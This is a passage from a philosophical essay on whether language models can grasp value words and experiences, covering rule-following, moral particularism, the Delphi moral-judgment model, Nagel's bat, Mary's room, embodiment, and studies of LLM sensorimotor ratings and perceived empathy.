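McDowell drew on a problem from Ludwig Wittgenstein. A teacher asks a pupil to keep adding two, and the pupil writes 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 1000. He then writes 1004 and 1008, and insists that he is going on in the same way. Everything he wrote up to 1000 fits both "add two" and "add two up to 1000, then add four".

In 1982, Saul Kripke gave the problem a sharper form. Imagine a woman who has never added a number as large as 57. Her past sums fit addition, but they also fit an operation that Kripke called "quus":

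x quus y = x + y if x and y are both less than 57, and 5 otherwise

If someone now asks her for 68 + 57, she should answer 125 if she has always meant "plus", but 5 if she has always meant "quus". Kripke's Wittgenstein argues that no fact about her past behaviour or her state of mind settles which she meant.

The same thing can happen with "cruel". Suppose a learner is considering two rules. Under rule A, an act is cruel if it causes suffering that the person responsible enjoys or doesn't care about. Under rule B, an act is cruel if it causes suffering that does the sufferer no good.

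| Case | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|
| A boy twists a cat's tail for fun | Cruel | Cruel |
| A guard eats in front of starving prisoners and laughs | Cruel | Cruel |
| An owner can't be bothered to give his dog water | Cruel | Cruel |
| A dentist drills to save a tooth and is sorry about the pain | Not cruel | Not cruel |
| **Next case:** a surgeon saves a patient's leg and relishes her screams | Cruel | Not cruel |

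The learner can't tell from the first four cases which rule to follow. Most people would probably call the surgeon cruel, which would eliminate rule B, but other rules would still fit all five cases. If n cases remain, there are 2ⁿ ways to label them (1,024 for ten cases), all consistent with the examples so far. A learner therefore has to find some continuations more natural than others. McDowell thinks that, for a word like "cruel", one continuation is natural because the word's users share a concern.

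However, the problem affects "add two" and "chair" as much as "cruel", so it can't show that value words are special. Blomberg thinks McDowell's argument is better off without it. If past uses never settle the next use, an outsider can't be sure of mastering even a word for a natural kind, and the third premise is doubtful too. Croom disagrees and defends McDowell's use of Wittgenstein.

### There must be a pattern to learn

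Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argued against a related view, moral particularism, in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000). Particularists deny that any finite set of principles can state, in descriptive terms, which acts are right. The view's best-known defender, Jonathan Dancy, emphasises that a reason can change with context. Nate Jackson recounts two of Dancy's examples in *Moral Particularism and the Role of Imaginary Cases* (2016). Having borrowed a book is normally a reason to return it, but not if the book turns out to be stolen. Pain normally counts against an action, but not when a father has no painless way to take a pin out of his daughter's heel.

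Frank Jackson and his coauthors can accept all this. In their example, we hear that someone broke a promise and think she acted wrongly. We then learn that she did it to save a life, and decide she was right. Later we learn that many more people died as a result, and return to our first judgment. Each time, we change our verdict because we learn a new descriptive fact.

Their argument starts from the widely accepted idea that two acts can't differ morally unless they also differ in some other way. In principle, then, one could replace "right" with a list:

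right = D₁ or D₂ or D₃ or …

where each D is a complete description of one possible right act. If the entries had nothing else in common, knowing the first fifty would not help anyone to recognise the fifty-first. But people learn the word from a limited number of examples and then apply it to new acts. So there must be a pattern in the descriptions, even if it is too complicated for anyone to state.

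Dancy had already answered this kind of charge in *Can a Particularist Learn the Difference Between Right and Wrong?* (1999). He accepted that he had to explain how people acquire moral concepts, but denied that learning from examples requires a kind of similarity that only believers in general principles can accept. According to Blomberg, he appealed to theories on which people classify things by their resemblance to typical examples, and to neural networks, which can learn to classify things without a definition. McDowell could answer more simply that there is a pattern, but it is evaluative, and only people who understand the concern behind the word can see it.

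The two debates are closely connected. Roberts (2011) argues in *Shapelessness and the Thick* that anyone who thinks thick concepts can't be split into description and evaluation must accept that they are shapeless, and therefore accept particularism. If Roberts is right, a successful argument for patterns would also threaten McDowell. Tsu, in *Shapelessness and predication*, finds no compelling argument against shapelessness in the work of Jackson, Pettit and Smith.

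Dancy's appeal to neural networks could also help his opponents. A trained network is a finite set of numbers that turns a description into a label. If a network labelled every possible act correctly, those numbers would amount to a finite rule for "right", although nobody could read it or use it to justify a decision. Particularists could reply that such a rule isn't a moral principle, and ask whether anyone could have found it without labels from people who already understood the word.

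### Delphi

*Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) describes a network of roughly this kind, called Delphi, which predicts people's moral judgments of everyday situations. The researchers took an 11-billion-parameter language model already trained on common-sense questions and trained it further on the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million judgments. For a situation such as "helping a friend spread fake news", Delphi outputs a class (good, bad or discretionary, meaning up to the person) and a short comment such as "it's bad".

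The researchers tested Delphi on 1,000 examples it had not seen in training, and human raters accepted 92.8% of its judgments. GPT-3 scored 60.2%, or 82.8% with examples in the prompt, and GPT-4 scored 79.5% without examples. Both GPT models are now old. In another test, Delphi reached 86.9% accuracy after training on 0.1% of the examples, fewer than 2,000, and 93.2% after training on all of them. We would expect this result if there is a pattern to learn. But the underlying model had already learned from a lot of human writing, so Delphi didn't begin as an outsider in McDowell's sense.

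For the most relevant test of particularism, researchers wrote 259 situations by adding context to simple acts. Delphi labeled "killing a bear" as "wrong", but changed the label to "okay" when the purpose was to save a child and back to "wrong" when the purpose was to please one. When added context shifted people's judgments, Delphi's shifted in the same direction every time, and by a similar amount in 74.5% of cases. A network can therefore learn from examples that the same act deserves different verdicts in different contexts. This fits both Dancy's suggestion about how people learn and his opponents' claim that the changes follow a pattern.

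Delphi's accuracy depends on how finely one scores its answers. *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022) reports 80.4% accuracy when Delphi chooses between good, discretionary and bad, and 94.5% when good and discretionary count as one class. So about 14 of every 100 answers must have confused good acts with ones that are up to the person. Jiang and colleagues point out that people don't draw this line sharply either.

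The scores are even weaker evidence about whether a model can apply thick concepts. Delphi's comments include words like "rude", "irresponsible" and "considerate", but for automatic scoring, the researchers sorted about 1,000 such phrases into positive and negative. A model that called a cruel act "rude" would therefore lose no points. The human raters could have objected to the wrong word, but they only had to decide whether the comment was plausible. A test of thick concepts would make the model choose between words that condemn different things, such as "cruel", "cowardly" and "rude".

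### Where Delphi went wrong

The researchers put an early version of Delphi online in 2021, and people sent it more than four million queries, according to *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021). Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* recounts that visitors soon got it to produce racist, sexist and pro-genocide verdicts. It also judged it okay to spend $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children, but called $15 billion "wasteful". Delphi had apparently learned that spending can be excessive, but not where most people would draw the line.

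Some of Delphi's mistakes occurred when an ordinary benefit appeared beside an enormous harm. Jiang and colleagues give the example of "performing genocide if it creates jobs", where people easily see that the jobs don't matter. When they combined Delphi with hand-written principles such as "do not kill", accuracy rose by 3.7% on difficult queries from the public and fell by 2.0% on ordinary ones. The gain suggests that Delphi had not learned from its examples how much weight to give a life in a strange case. Discover's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas* describes similar trouble with unlawful acts such as running a red light, which an emergency might excuse but being in a hurry does not.

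Delphi learned mostly from the judgments of educated white Americans, and other mistakes came from applying one community's norms to another. It labeled kissing someone's cheek in greeting "normal" in France and "rude" in Vietnam, but it also labeled eating with the left hand normal in India, where people find it offensive. Understanding the point of a norm can help here. Someone who knows that people regard the left hand as unclean can guess, without having seen an example, that they would also dislike being handed food with it.

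The researchers also tested Delphi with about 8,000 statements that a particular group has a particular human right. Delphi disagreed with 1.3% of them, most often when the group was poor or homeless. The researchers treat every disagreement as bias, but "poor people have the right to own property" can mean either that they are entitled to own property or that their country's law lets them. When the researchers changed "have" to "should have", Delphi disagreed with only 0.2% of the statements, so it may have treated some of the originals as claims about the world as it is.

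*A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), a response to the first version, criticises the training data for treating it as a moral judgment that drinking soy milk is "bad" for someone with a soy allergy, or that a Mormon "shouldn't" drink coffee. The first is medical advice and the second is a religious rule. Merging them resembles the overlap between kinds of goodness that researchers have found inside language models. The response also questions whether anyone could say what a representative sample of moral situations would look like. Without a representative sample, the 92.8% figure measures success only on situations like those in the Norm Bank, and we don't know how much of moral life they cover.

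### What would success on new cases show?

Delphi's test items were new to it, but most were of a familiar type. McDowell's argument concerns cases that have no obvious similarity to earlier ones. There is little evidence about how newer models handle such cases. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluate the ethical competence of language models, and found that most check whether models match human judgments on curated scenarios. Haas and colleagues proposed unfamiliar questions but reported no results. Current models are far stronger than those compared with Delphi and may do well on such questions.

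If they did, it would show that a system can apply value words without having grown up in the community that uses them. Hare would welcome this result, but McDowell and Williams could accept it too. They deny only that an outsider can succeed without making sense of the community's concerns, and text contains plenty of evidence of those concerns. People who call an act cruel often say why it appalled them, and others offer excuses for it. A model that learns these connections learns the conceptual role of "cruel", and a defender of McDowell could say this makes it something like Williams's insightful observer.

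Test questions can also contain part of the judgment the model is asked to make. Delphi's questions included skipping work "because you feel lazy" and ignoring a call from parents "who abandoned you". "Lazy" and "abandoned" already carry a judgment, so a model that had learned only that such words go with bad verdicts would often be right.

A better test would use an invented value word from an invented community and describe every act without evaluative language. One group of models would see 30 labelled acts. A second group would see the same acts and also be told what the community cares about, such as never making a guest feel like a burden. If both groups labelled unusual new acts equally well, that would suggest the examples had been enough. If only the second group did well, McDowell's view would look stronger. Equal success wouldn't be conclusive, because the first group might have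 worked out the concern from the examples. To check, researchers could use probes to look for a representation of the concern in the first group, then suppress it and see whether those models still labelled new acts correctly.

The answer also depends on the word. The non-cognitivist Simon Blackburn thinks that "cruel" and "courageous" have a descriptive shape, while "funny" and "gross" don't, so he would expect an outsider to be able to learn to apply "cruel". He also rejects McDowell's second premise. In his view, we can use "funny" consistently even if the things we call funny have no feature in common, as long as we worry when we react differently to two cases and can't find a difference between them.

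"Funny" also shows how a model could succeed without finding any common feature. Someone with no sense of humour could learn to predict which jokes an audience will laugh at by studying the audience. Similarly, a model might predict what people will call cruel by modelling the people, not by detecting anything that cruel acts share. It would have mastered the word's use from outside, which counts against McDowell's fourth premise. But it would not have found the pattern in the acts themselves that Jackson, Pettit and Smith were looking for.

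A defender of McDowell could add that predicting a community's judgments is different from making them. People sometimes extend a value word to something most of their neighbours accept, as the first critics of solitary confinement did when they called it cruel. They based that judgment on what the prisoners suffered, not on a prediction of what other people would say, and they asked others to look at that suffering too. A model trained to match the majority of that time would have scored best by disagreeing with them.

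## Does understanding an experience require having had it?

Charles Dickens, an early critic of solitary confinement, visited a Philadelphia prison in 1842 and talked to men who had spent years alone in their cells. He claimed to know for certain what they felt, but he also wrote of a depth of suffering "which none but the sufferers themselves can fathom". If he was right on both points, an outsider can understand an experience well enough to condemn it and still miss something. Philosophers disagree about what the outsider misses, and about whether a language model, which may never have experienced anything, misses far more than Dickens did.

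### The bat and the colour scientist

Thomas Nagel's essay "What Is It Like to Be a Bat?" (1974) is the best-known argument that knowledge from outside isn't enough to understand an experience. Bats find their way by calling out and listening to the echoes. You can imagine hanging upside down in an attic and catching insects in your mouth, but Nagel thought this tells you only what it would be like for you to behave like a bat, not what it is like for the bat. He thought a complete description of the bat's brain wouldn't help either, because science becomes objective by leaving particular points of view behind, and the bat's point of view is what we want to understand.

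Nagel was less pessimistic about understanding other people. He thought we can take up someone else's point of view if we are enough like them, and that this gets harder as the differences grow. A man who has just lost his mother may therefore be well placed to understand the woman who said "It's a relief" after her father died. To understand her in this way, a language model would need a point of view of its own, and nobody knows whether it has one.

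Frank Jackson made a related argument in 1982. He imagined Mary, a scientist who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room and has learned everything science can tell her about colour vision. One day she leaves the room and sees a ripe tomato.

1. Before she leaves, Mary knows every physical fact about seeing red.
2. When she sees the tomato, she learns something about seeing red.
3. So there is something to know about seeing red besides the physical facts.

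Jackson was attacking physicalism, the view that the physical facts are all the facts there are, and he later changed his mind about the conclusion. The second premise matters more here because Mary, like a text-only model, has learned about red from descriptions, so if she still has something to learn, the model does too.

David Lewis replied that Mary gains an ability, not a fact. After seeing the tomato, she can remember the experience, imagine it and recognise it when it happens again. Similarly, someone who has read every book about cycling gains a skill when she learns to ride, even if the books left out no facts.

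Earl Conee answered with the case of Martha, who is very good at picturing shades that lie between two others. She has seen burgundy and fire red, but not cherry red, which is halfway between them. She has the ability to imagine cherry red, but until she does so, she doesn't know what seeing it is like. Knowing what an experience is like therefore seems to be more than an ability. But Martha's case also shows how a person can learn what an unfamiliar experience is like by working from familiar ones, and Mary had no other colours to work from.

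### Bodies that need things

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who criticised AI research from the 1960s onwards, thought that much human understanding is a bodily skill. A learner driver changes gear at a speed the instructor has named, while an expert responds to the sound of the engine and the feel of the road, and often can't say what rule she follows. A hospice nurse's sense of when to speak or keep quiet might be a similar skill.

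Dreyfus was mainly attacking programs that followed explicit rules, which language models don't do. But in 1992 he also argued that a neural network would generalise from examples as people do only if it shared their needs, desires and kind of body, because these determine which similarities matter. This extends McDowell's point about shared concerns to the body. Language models have no bodies, yet they now generalise in human-like ways far more often than one would expect if Dreyfus were right. His defenders could say that the models have picked up our sense of what matters from text written by people with bodies.

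Kadambi, Aziz-Zadeh and colleagues argue in *Embodiment in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025; later published in *Neuron*, according to UCLA Health) that contact with the outside world isn't enough. They distinguish external embodiment, which means acting in a physical or virtual world, from internal embodiment, which means continuously monitoring and regulating one's own state. A human body must keep its temperature, water and blood sugar within narrow limits to survive. Kadambi and colleagues think this makes signals from inside the body fundamentally different data from sights and sounds. Some models have gained external embodiment through robots, but models still use the word "hunger" without having needed food.

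Some of their evidence concerns perception, which is a different problem. A point-light display shows a human figure as about a dozen dots at the joints, and people recognise it at once. Gemini 2.0 identified one as a constellation. Later models recognised the upright figure, but several, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, failed to recognise it when it was rotated by 20 degrees. The improvement between versions came without any internal embodiment.

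They also cite a more relevant result, in which simulated agents that had to keep their own internal states stable helped each other only when one agent's state depended on the other's. This suggests that internal needs can give a system a reason to care. It doesn't show that those needs are necessary for understanding, since an agent might know that its neighbour is hungry and do nothing.

Kadambi and colleagues suggest testing models in environments where energy or temperature varies, to see whether a model will rest or look for food when that conflicts with its task. A model could pass by tracking a number, as someone playing a computer game feeds a character. Passing would show that the model can regulate a variable, but Nagel could still ask whether there is anything it is like for the model when the number falls.

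In *What AI Can't Know*, a December 2026 essay, the psychologist M. J. Crockett argues that ethical wisdom is embodied and grows out of relationships, and that nobody can program compassion. Crockett describes lying in the grass with a Zen teacher, Roshi Joan Halifax, a few days before Halifax had heart surgery, and remarks that you can't do this with a chatbot. A chatbot can't offer that companionship, but it is less clear that knowledge requires it. Crockett also recalls first encountering the Buddhist teachings that we suffer and that nothing lasts, and instantly seeing that it was futile to look for perfect answers. Some ethical understanding can apparently come from a few words, at least to someone whose own suffering and loss give those words something to apply to.

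### Feelings that depend on how we describe them

In a 1977 essay, Charles Taylor called people "self-interpreting animals". He argued that feelings like shame and remorse depend partly on how a person understands her situation. A toothache hurts whatever she thinks about it, but she can't feel remorse without thinking that she did something wrong. If the grieving woman decides that her relief was disloyal to her father, she will probably feel ashamed of it. If she later realises that what ended was her fear of breaking a promise to him, the shame may go and the relief may feel different. On Taylor's view, nobody could find out what she feels without also considering how she interprets it.

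Taylor didn't think that people are always right about themselves. A friend may see what the woman feels before she does, but can only offer another interpretation, which the woman may or may not come to recognise as her own. Taylor also thought that someone who can't make sense of another way of life may lack more than information, and that the right advice is sometimes "change yourself".

This is another reason to worry about interpretive closure. A model's wrong guess about why Alex offered somebody a concert ticket doesn't change Alex's reasons. But if a model tells a mourner that she is really feeling guilty, she may come to believe it and then start to feel guilty.

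However, Taylor's argument also gives some support to learning from text. If shame depends on ideas like loyalty and dignity, then it depends partly on something that people can put into words and a model can learn about. Mary could not have got a similar start on understanding red from anything she read.

### Lives that somebody else has lived

Stephen Crane was born six years after the American Civil War ended. He had never seen a battle when he published *The Red Badge of Courage* in 1895, a novel about a young soldier who runs away from the fighting. The book convinced some veterans that he must have served. Crane had read soldiers' recollections, and he said he had learned about the rage of conflict on the football field.

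Historians explain the choices of people whose way of life has disappeared, and therapists help people through losses they haven't suffered themselves. Having had an experience can even make it harder to understand someone else's. A woman who felt only relief when her father died may assume that a friend whose father has died feels the same, while a therapist whose parents are both alive might ask the friend how she feels.

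Understanding an experience comes in degrees. A reader of Crane's novel may be able to predict that the soldier will run, see why running made sense to him, and imagine some of his fear, without feeling exactly what he would have felt. If understanding requires exactly the same feeling, then hardly anybody understands anyone else, and language models would not be unusual in failing to understand people.

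But Crane had been frightened before, and therapists have had losses of their own. Like Martha with her shades of red, they can use experiences they have had to understand one they haven't. Their success shows that people can understand an experience without having lived through the same thing, but not that a system could do so with no experience at all.

### Rating a flower by its smell

If experience teaches us things that text leaves out, models should do worst on the parts of a word's meaning that are closest to the senses and the body. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, using two existing sets of human ratings covering about 4,400 English words. In one set, 829 people rated words on features such as how pleasant, exciting or easy to imagine they were. In the other, 3,500 people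 rated how strongly they experienced what each word stands for through six senses, including the sense of the body's internal state, and through actions of five body parts.

The researchers gave four models almost the same instructions. When asked how much they experienced a word through their senses or movement, the models kept replying that they had no biological body, so the researchers asked how much "human beings" experience it instead.

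GPT-4's ratings had a correlation with people's average ratings of 0.93 for pleasantness, 0.76 for touch and 0.66 for actions of the hand and arm. People also disagree with each other, so Xu and colleagues compared each model with individuals. This table shows on how many features they found no evidence that a model was less similar to a person than two people were to each other:

| Model | General features (of 7) | Senses (of 6) | Parts of the body (of 5) |
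|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

All four models did worse on the senses and the body, but GPT-4 did much better than the others, and even GPT-4 is now an old model.

GPT-4 and Gemini were trained on images as well as text, while GPT-3.5 and PaLM were trained only on text. To estimate the effect of the images, Xu and colleagues measured how strongly people's ratings of each feature correlate with their ratings of vision. Ratings of touch and ease of imagining correlate strongly with those of vision, for example, while ratings of taste hardly do. GPT-4 tended to improve more on GPT-3.5 for features with a stronger correlation, which accounted for about 70% of the variation in improvement between features, compared with 26% for Gemini and PaLM. This only suggests that the images caused the improvement, because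 the models also differed in other ways and their developers have published little about how they trained them.

Newer results make images look less important. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) had 21 models rate 751 nouns on 14 scales. Averaged over the scales for colour, shape, sound, touch, and taste and smell, the correlation with people's ratings was 0.87 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.85 for GPT-5.4. Llama 3.1, which processes only text, scored −0.16 with 8 billion parameters but 0.73 with 70 billion. The text-only Qwen 3 with 8 billion parameters scored 0.81, while a version of the same size that also processes images scored 0.30. A model can therefore learn from text alone roughly how strongly people connect a word with their senses, and training on images doesn't guarantee that it will.

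The weakness on movement has lasted longer. On the single scale for self-motion, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.39 and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 0.12. Xu and colleagues suggest that people write less about movement than about what they see and hear, or that knowledge of movement depends more on having a body. Neither idea explains why the small Gemma 3 12B scored 0.69. Perhaps the models interpreted "self-motion" differently, since it could mean moving one's own limbs or anything that moves by itself.

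Training on ratings can also close much of the gap. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?* (Wu, Conde and colleagues, 2026), the researchers trained GPT-4o-mini further on people's sensory and motor ratings. They then tested how well it arranged words by their similarity. Suppose people rate pasta 3 for smell and 5 for taste, noodles 2 and 5, and roses 5 and 0. The distance between two words is

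d = √((difference in smell)² + (difference in taste)²)

so pasta is 1 from noodles and about 5.4 from roses. Researchers calculate such distances for every pair of words, using all the senses and parts of the body, and check whether the model puts the pairs in the same order as people do. Training raised the correlation from 0.19 to 0.72. For example, GPT-4o-mini had given "shouter" a fairly flat profile, but after training it gave high ratings for hearing and the mouth.

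The model received only words and numbers during this training, and even Dutch ratings raised its score on English words to 0.58. So the original gap can't show that a body is necessary for giving such ratings. But closing the gap doesn't show that the model knows what shouting is like, because the questions are about how strongly people experience things, and Mary could have answered all the ones about colour before she left her room.

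### What comes to mind

Chlapanis and colleagues also tested which associations models produce without being asked about any particular sense or feeling. Each model listed four things it associated with each of 293 abstract nouns. An answer for "sympathy" might be "hug, friends, joy, sun". Another model sorted the answers into things we sense, inner states and emotions, social situations, and verbal associations. Models gave more verbal associations and fewer inner states than people did. The researchers also compared which nouns prompted which kinds of answer. No model's correlation with people exceeded 0.37, while they estimated that two groups of people would reach 0.97. Larger models did no better.

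The difference is probably real, but those two numbers exaggerate it. The second compares the averages of two groups, whereas each model was a single respondent that answered ten times. The human answers also came from a study of German words, while the models saw English translations. A second experiment gave similar results, except that the models were also well below people on concrete words, where their best correlation was 0.53. The gap therefore isn't specific to emotions or abstract ideas.

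The models did much better when they rated words for emotion directly, so they had more information about people's inner lives than they produced unprompted. A person asked about sympathy may remember being hugged, while a model may encode the association between sympathy and hugs but still produce a near-synonym first.

### Colour without sight

People blind from birth are a closer comparison to AI systems than novelists are, because they lack a whole kind of experience. Kennington asks his students what "red" means, and they can't define it. He concludes that we learn the word through experience of red things. John Locke made a similar point in 1690 with the story of a blind man who studied colour and then announced that scarlet was like the sound of a trumpet.

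Blind people understand colour much better than Locke's story suggests. In a 2021 study, Judy Kim, Marina Bedny and colleagues found that blind adults were less likely than sighted adults to say that bananas are yellow or stop signs red. But the two groups reasoned about colour in much the same way. Both thought that two bananas, or two stop signs, were more likely to share a colour than two cars. They also gave similar explanations and drew similar conclusions about invented objects. The blind participants had apparently learned from conversation why things have the colours they do, even when they hadn't learned which colour a thing was.

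Language can also teach associations with colours. Many people blind from birth associate red with heat and blue with cold, as sighted people do. Jeroen van Paridon and colleagues found in 2021 that word vectors calculated from text partly predicted both groups' ratings of such associations.

These studies count against the idea that people without an experience can only repeat facts about it, but they don't show that text alone is enough for understanding. A blind person can also feel heat, touch a banana as it ripens, and ask a friend why it matters that two socks match. Blind people understand a great deal about colour without knowing what it is like to see it, which is what Mary learned from the tomato. The word ratings could establish at most the same kind of understanding in a language model.

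### Being understood and feeling understood

Someone who confides in a chatbot may care more about feeling understood than about whether it has lived through anything. But people can feel understood when nobody has understood them. In 1948 the psychologist Bertram Forer gave all his students the same personality description, which each of them thought was individual. On average, they rated its accuracy above 4 out of 5. The opposite happens too, as when a teenager is sure that nobody understands her, although her mother understands her very well.

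Whether a reply feels empathic depends partly on who people think wrote it. In nine studies with more than 6,000 participants, published in 2025 by Matan Rubin, Anat Perry and colleagues, a language model wrote sympathetic replies to emotional situations that people had described. The researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that AI had. Participants rated the replies as more empathic and supportive when they thought a person had written them. They also gave lower ratings to supposedly human replies if they suspected that the writer had used AI. The stated author made the most difference for replies that emphasised sharing the person's feelings or caring about them.

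An earlier study by Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak (2024) separated the effect of who wrote a message from the effect of whether it was labeled as AI or human. Messages written by AI made people feel more heard than messages written by other people, and the AI was better at identifying their emotions. But people felt less heard when they believed a message came from AI.

People who rate the same words lower when they come from AI may be responding sensibly to what they have learned about the source, not showing prejudice. "I feel for you" is a claim about the writer's feelings, which may be true of a friend and false of a machine. A human reply also shows that somebody spent time on it.

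The label doesn't change how well the words fit what the person described, though, so the lower ratings aren't evidence that the AI misunderstood. High ratings are only weak evidence that it understood, because a warm reply about grief could comfort the woman who lost her father even if it missed that she was relieved because she could no longer break her promise.
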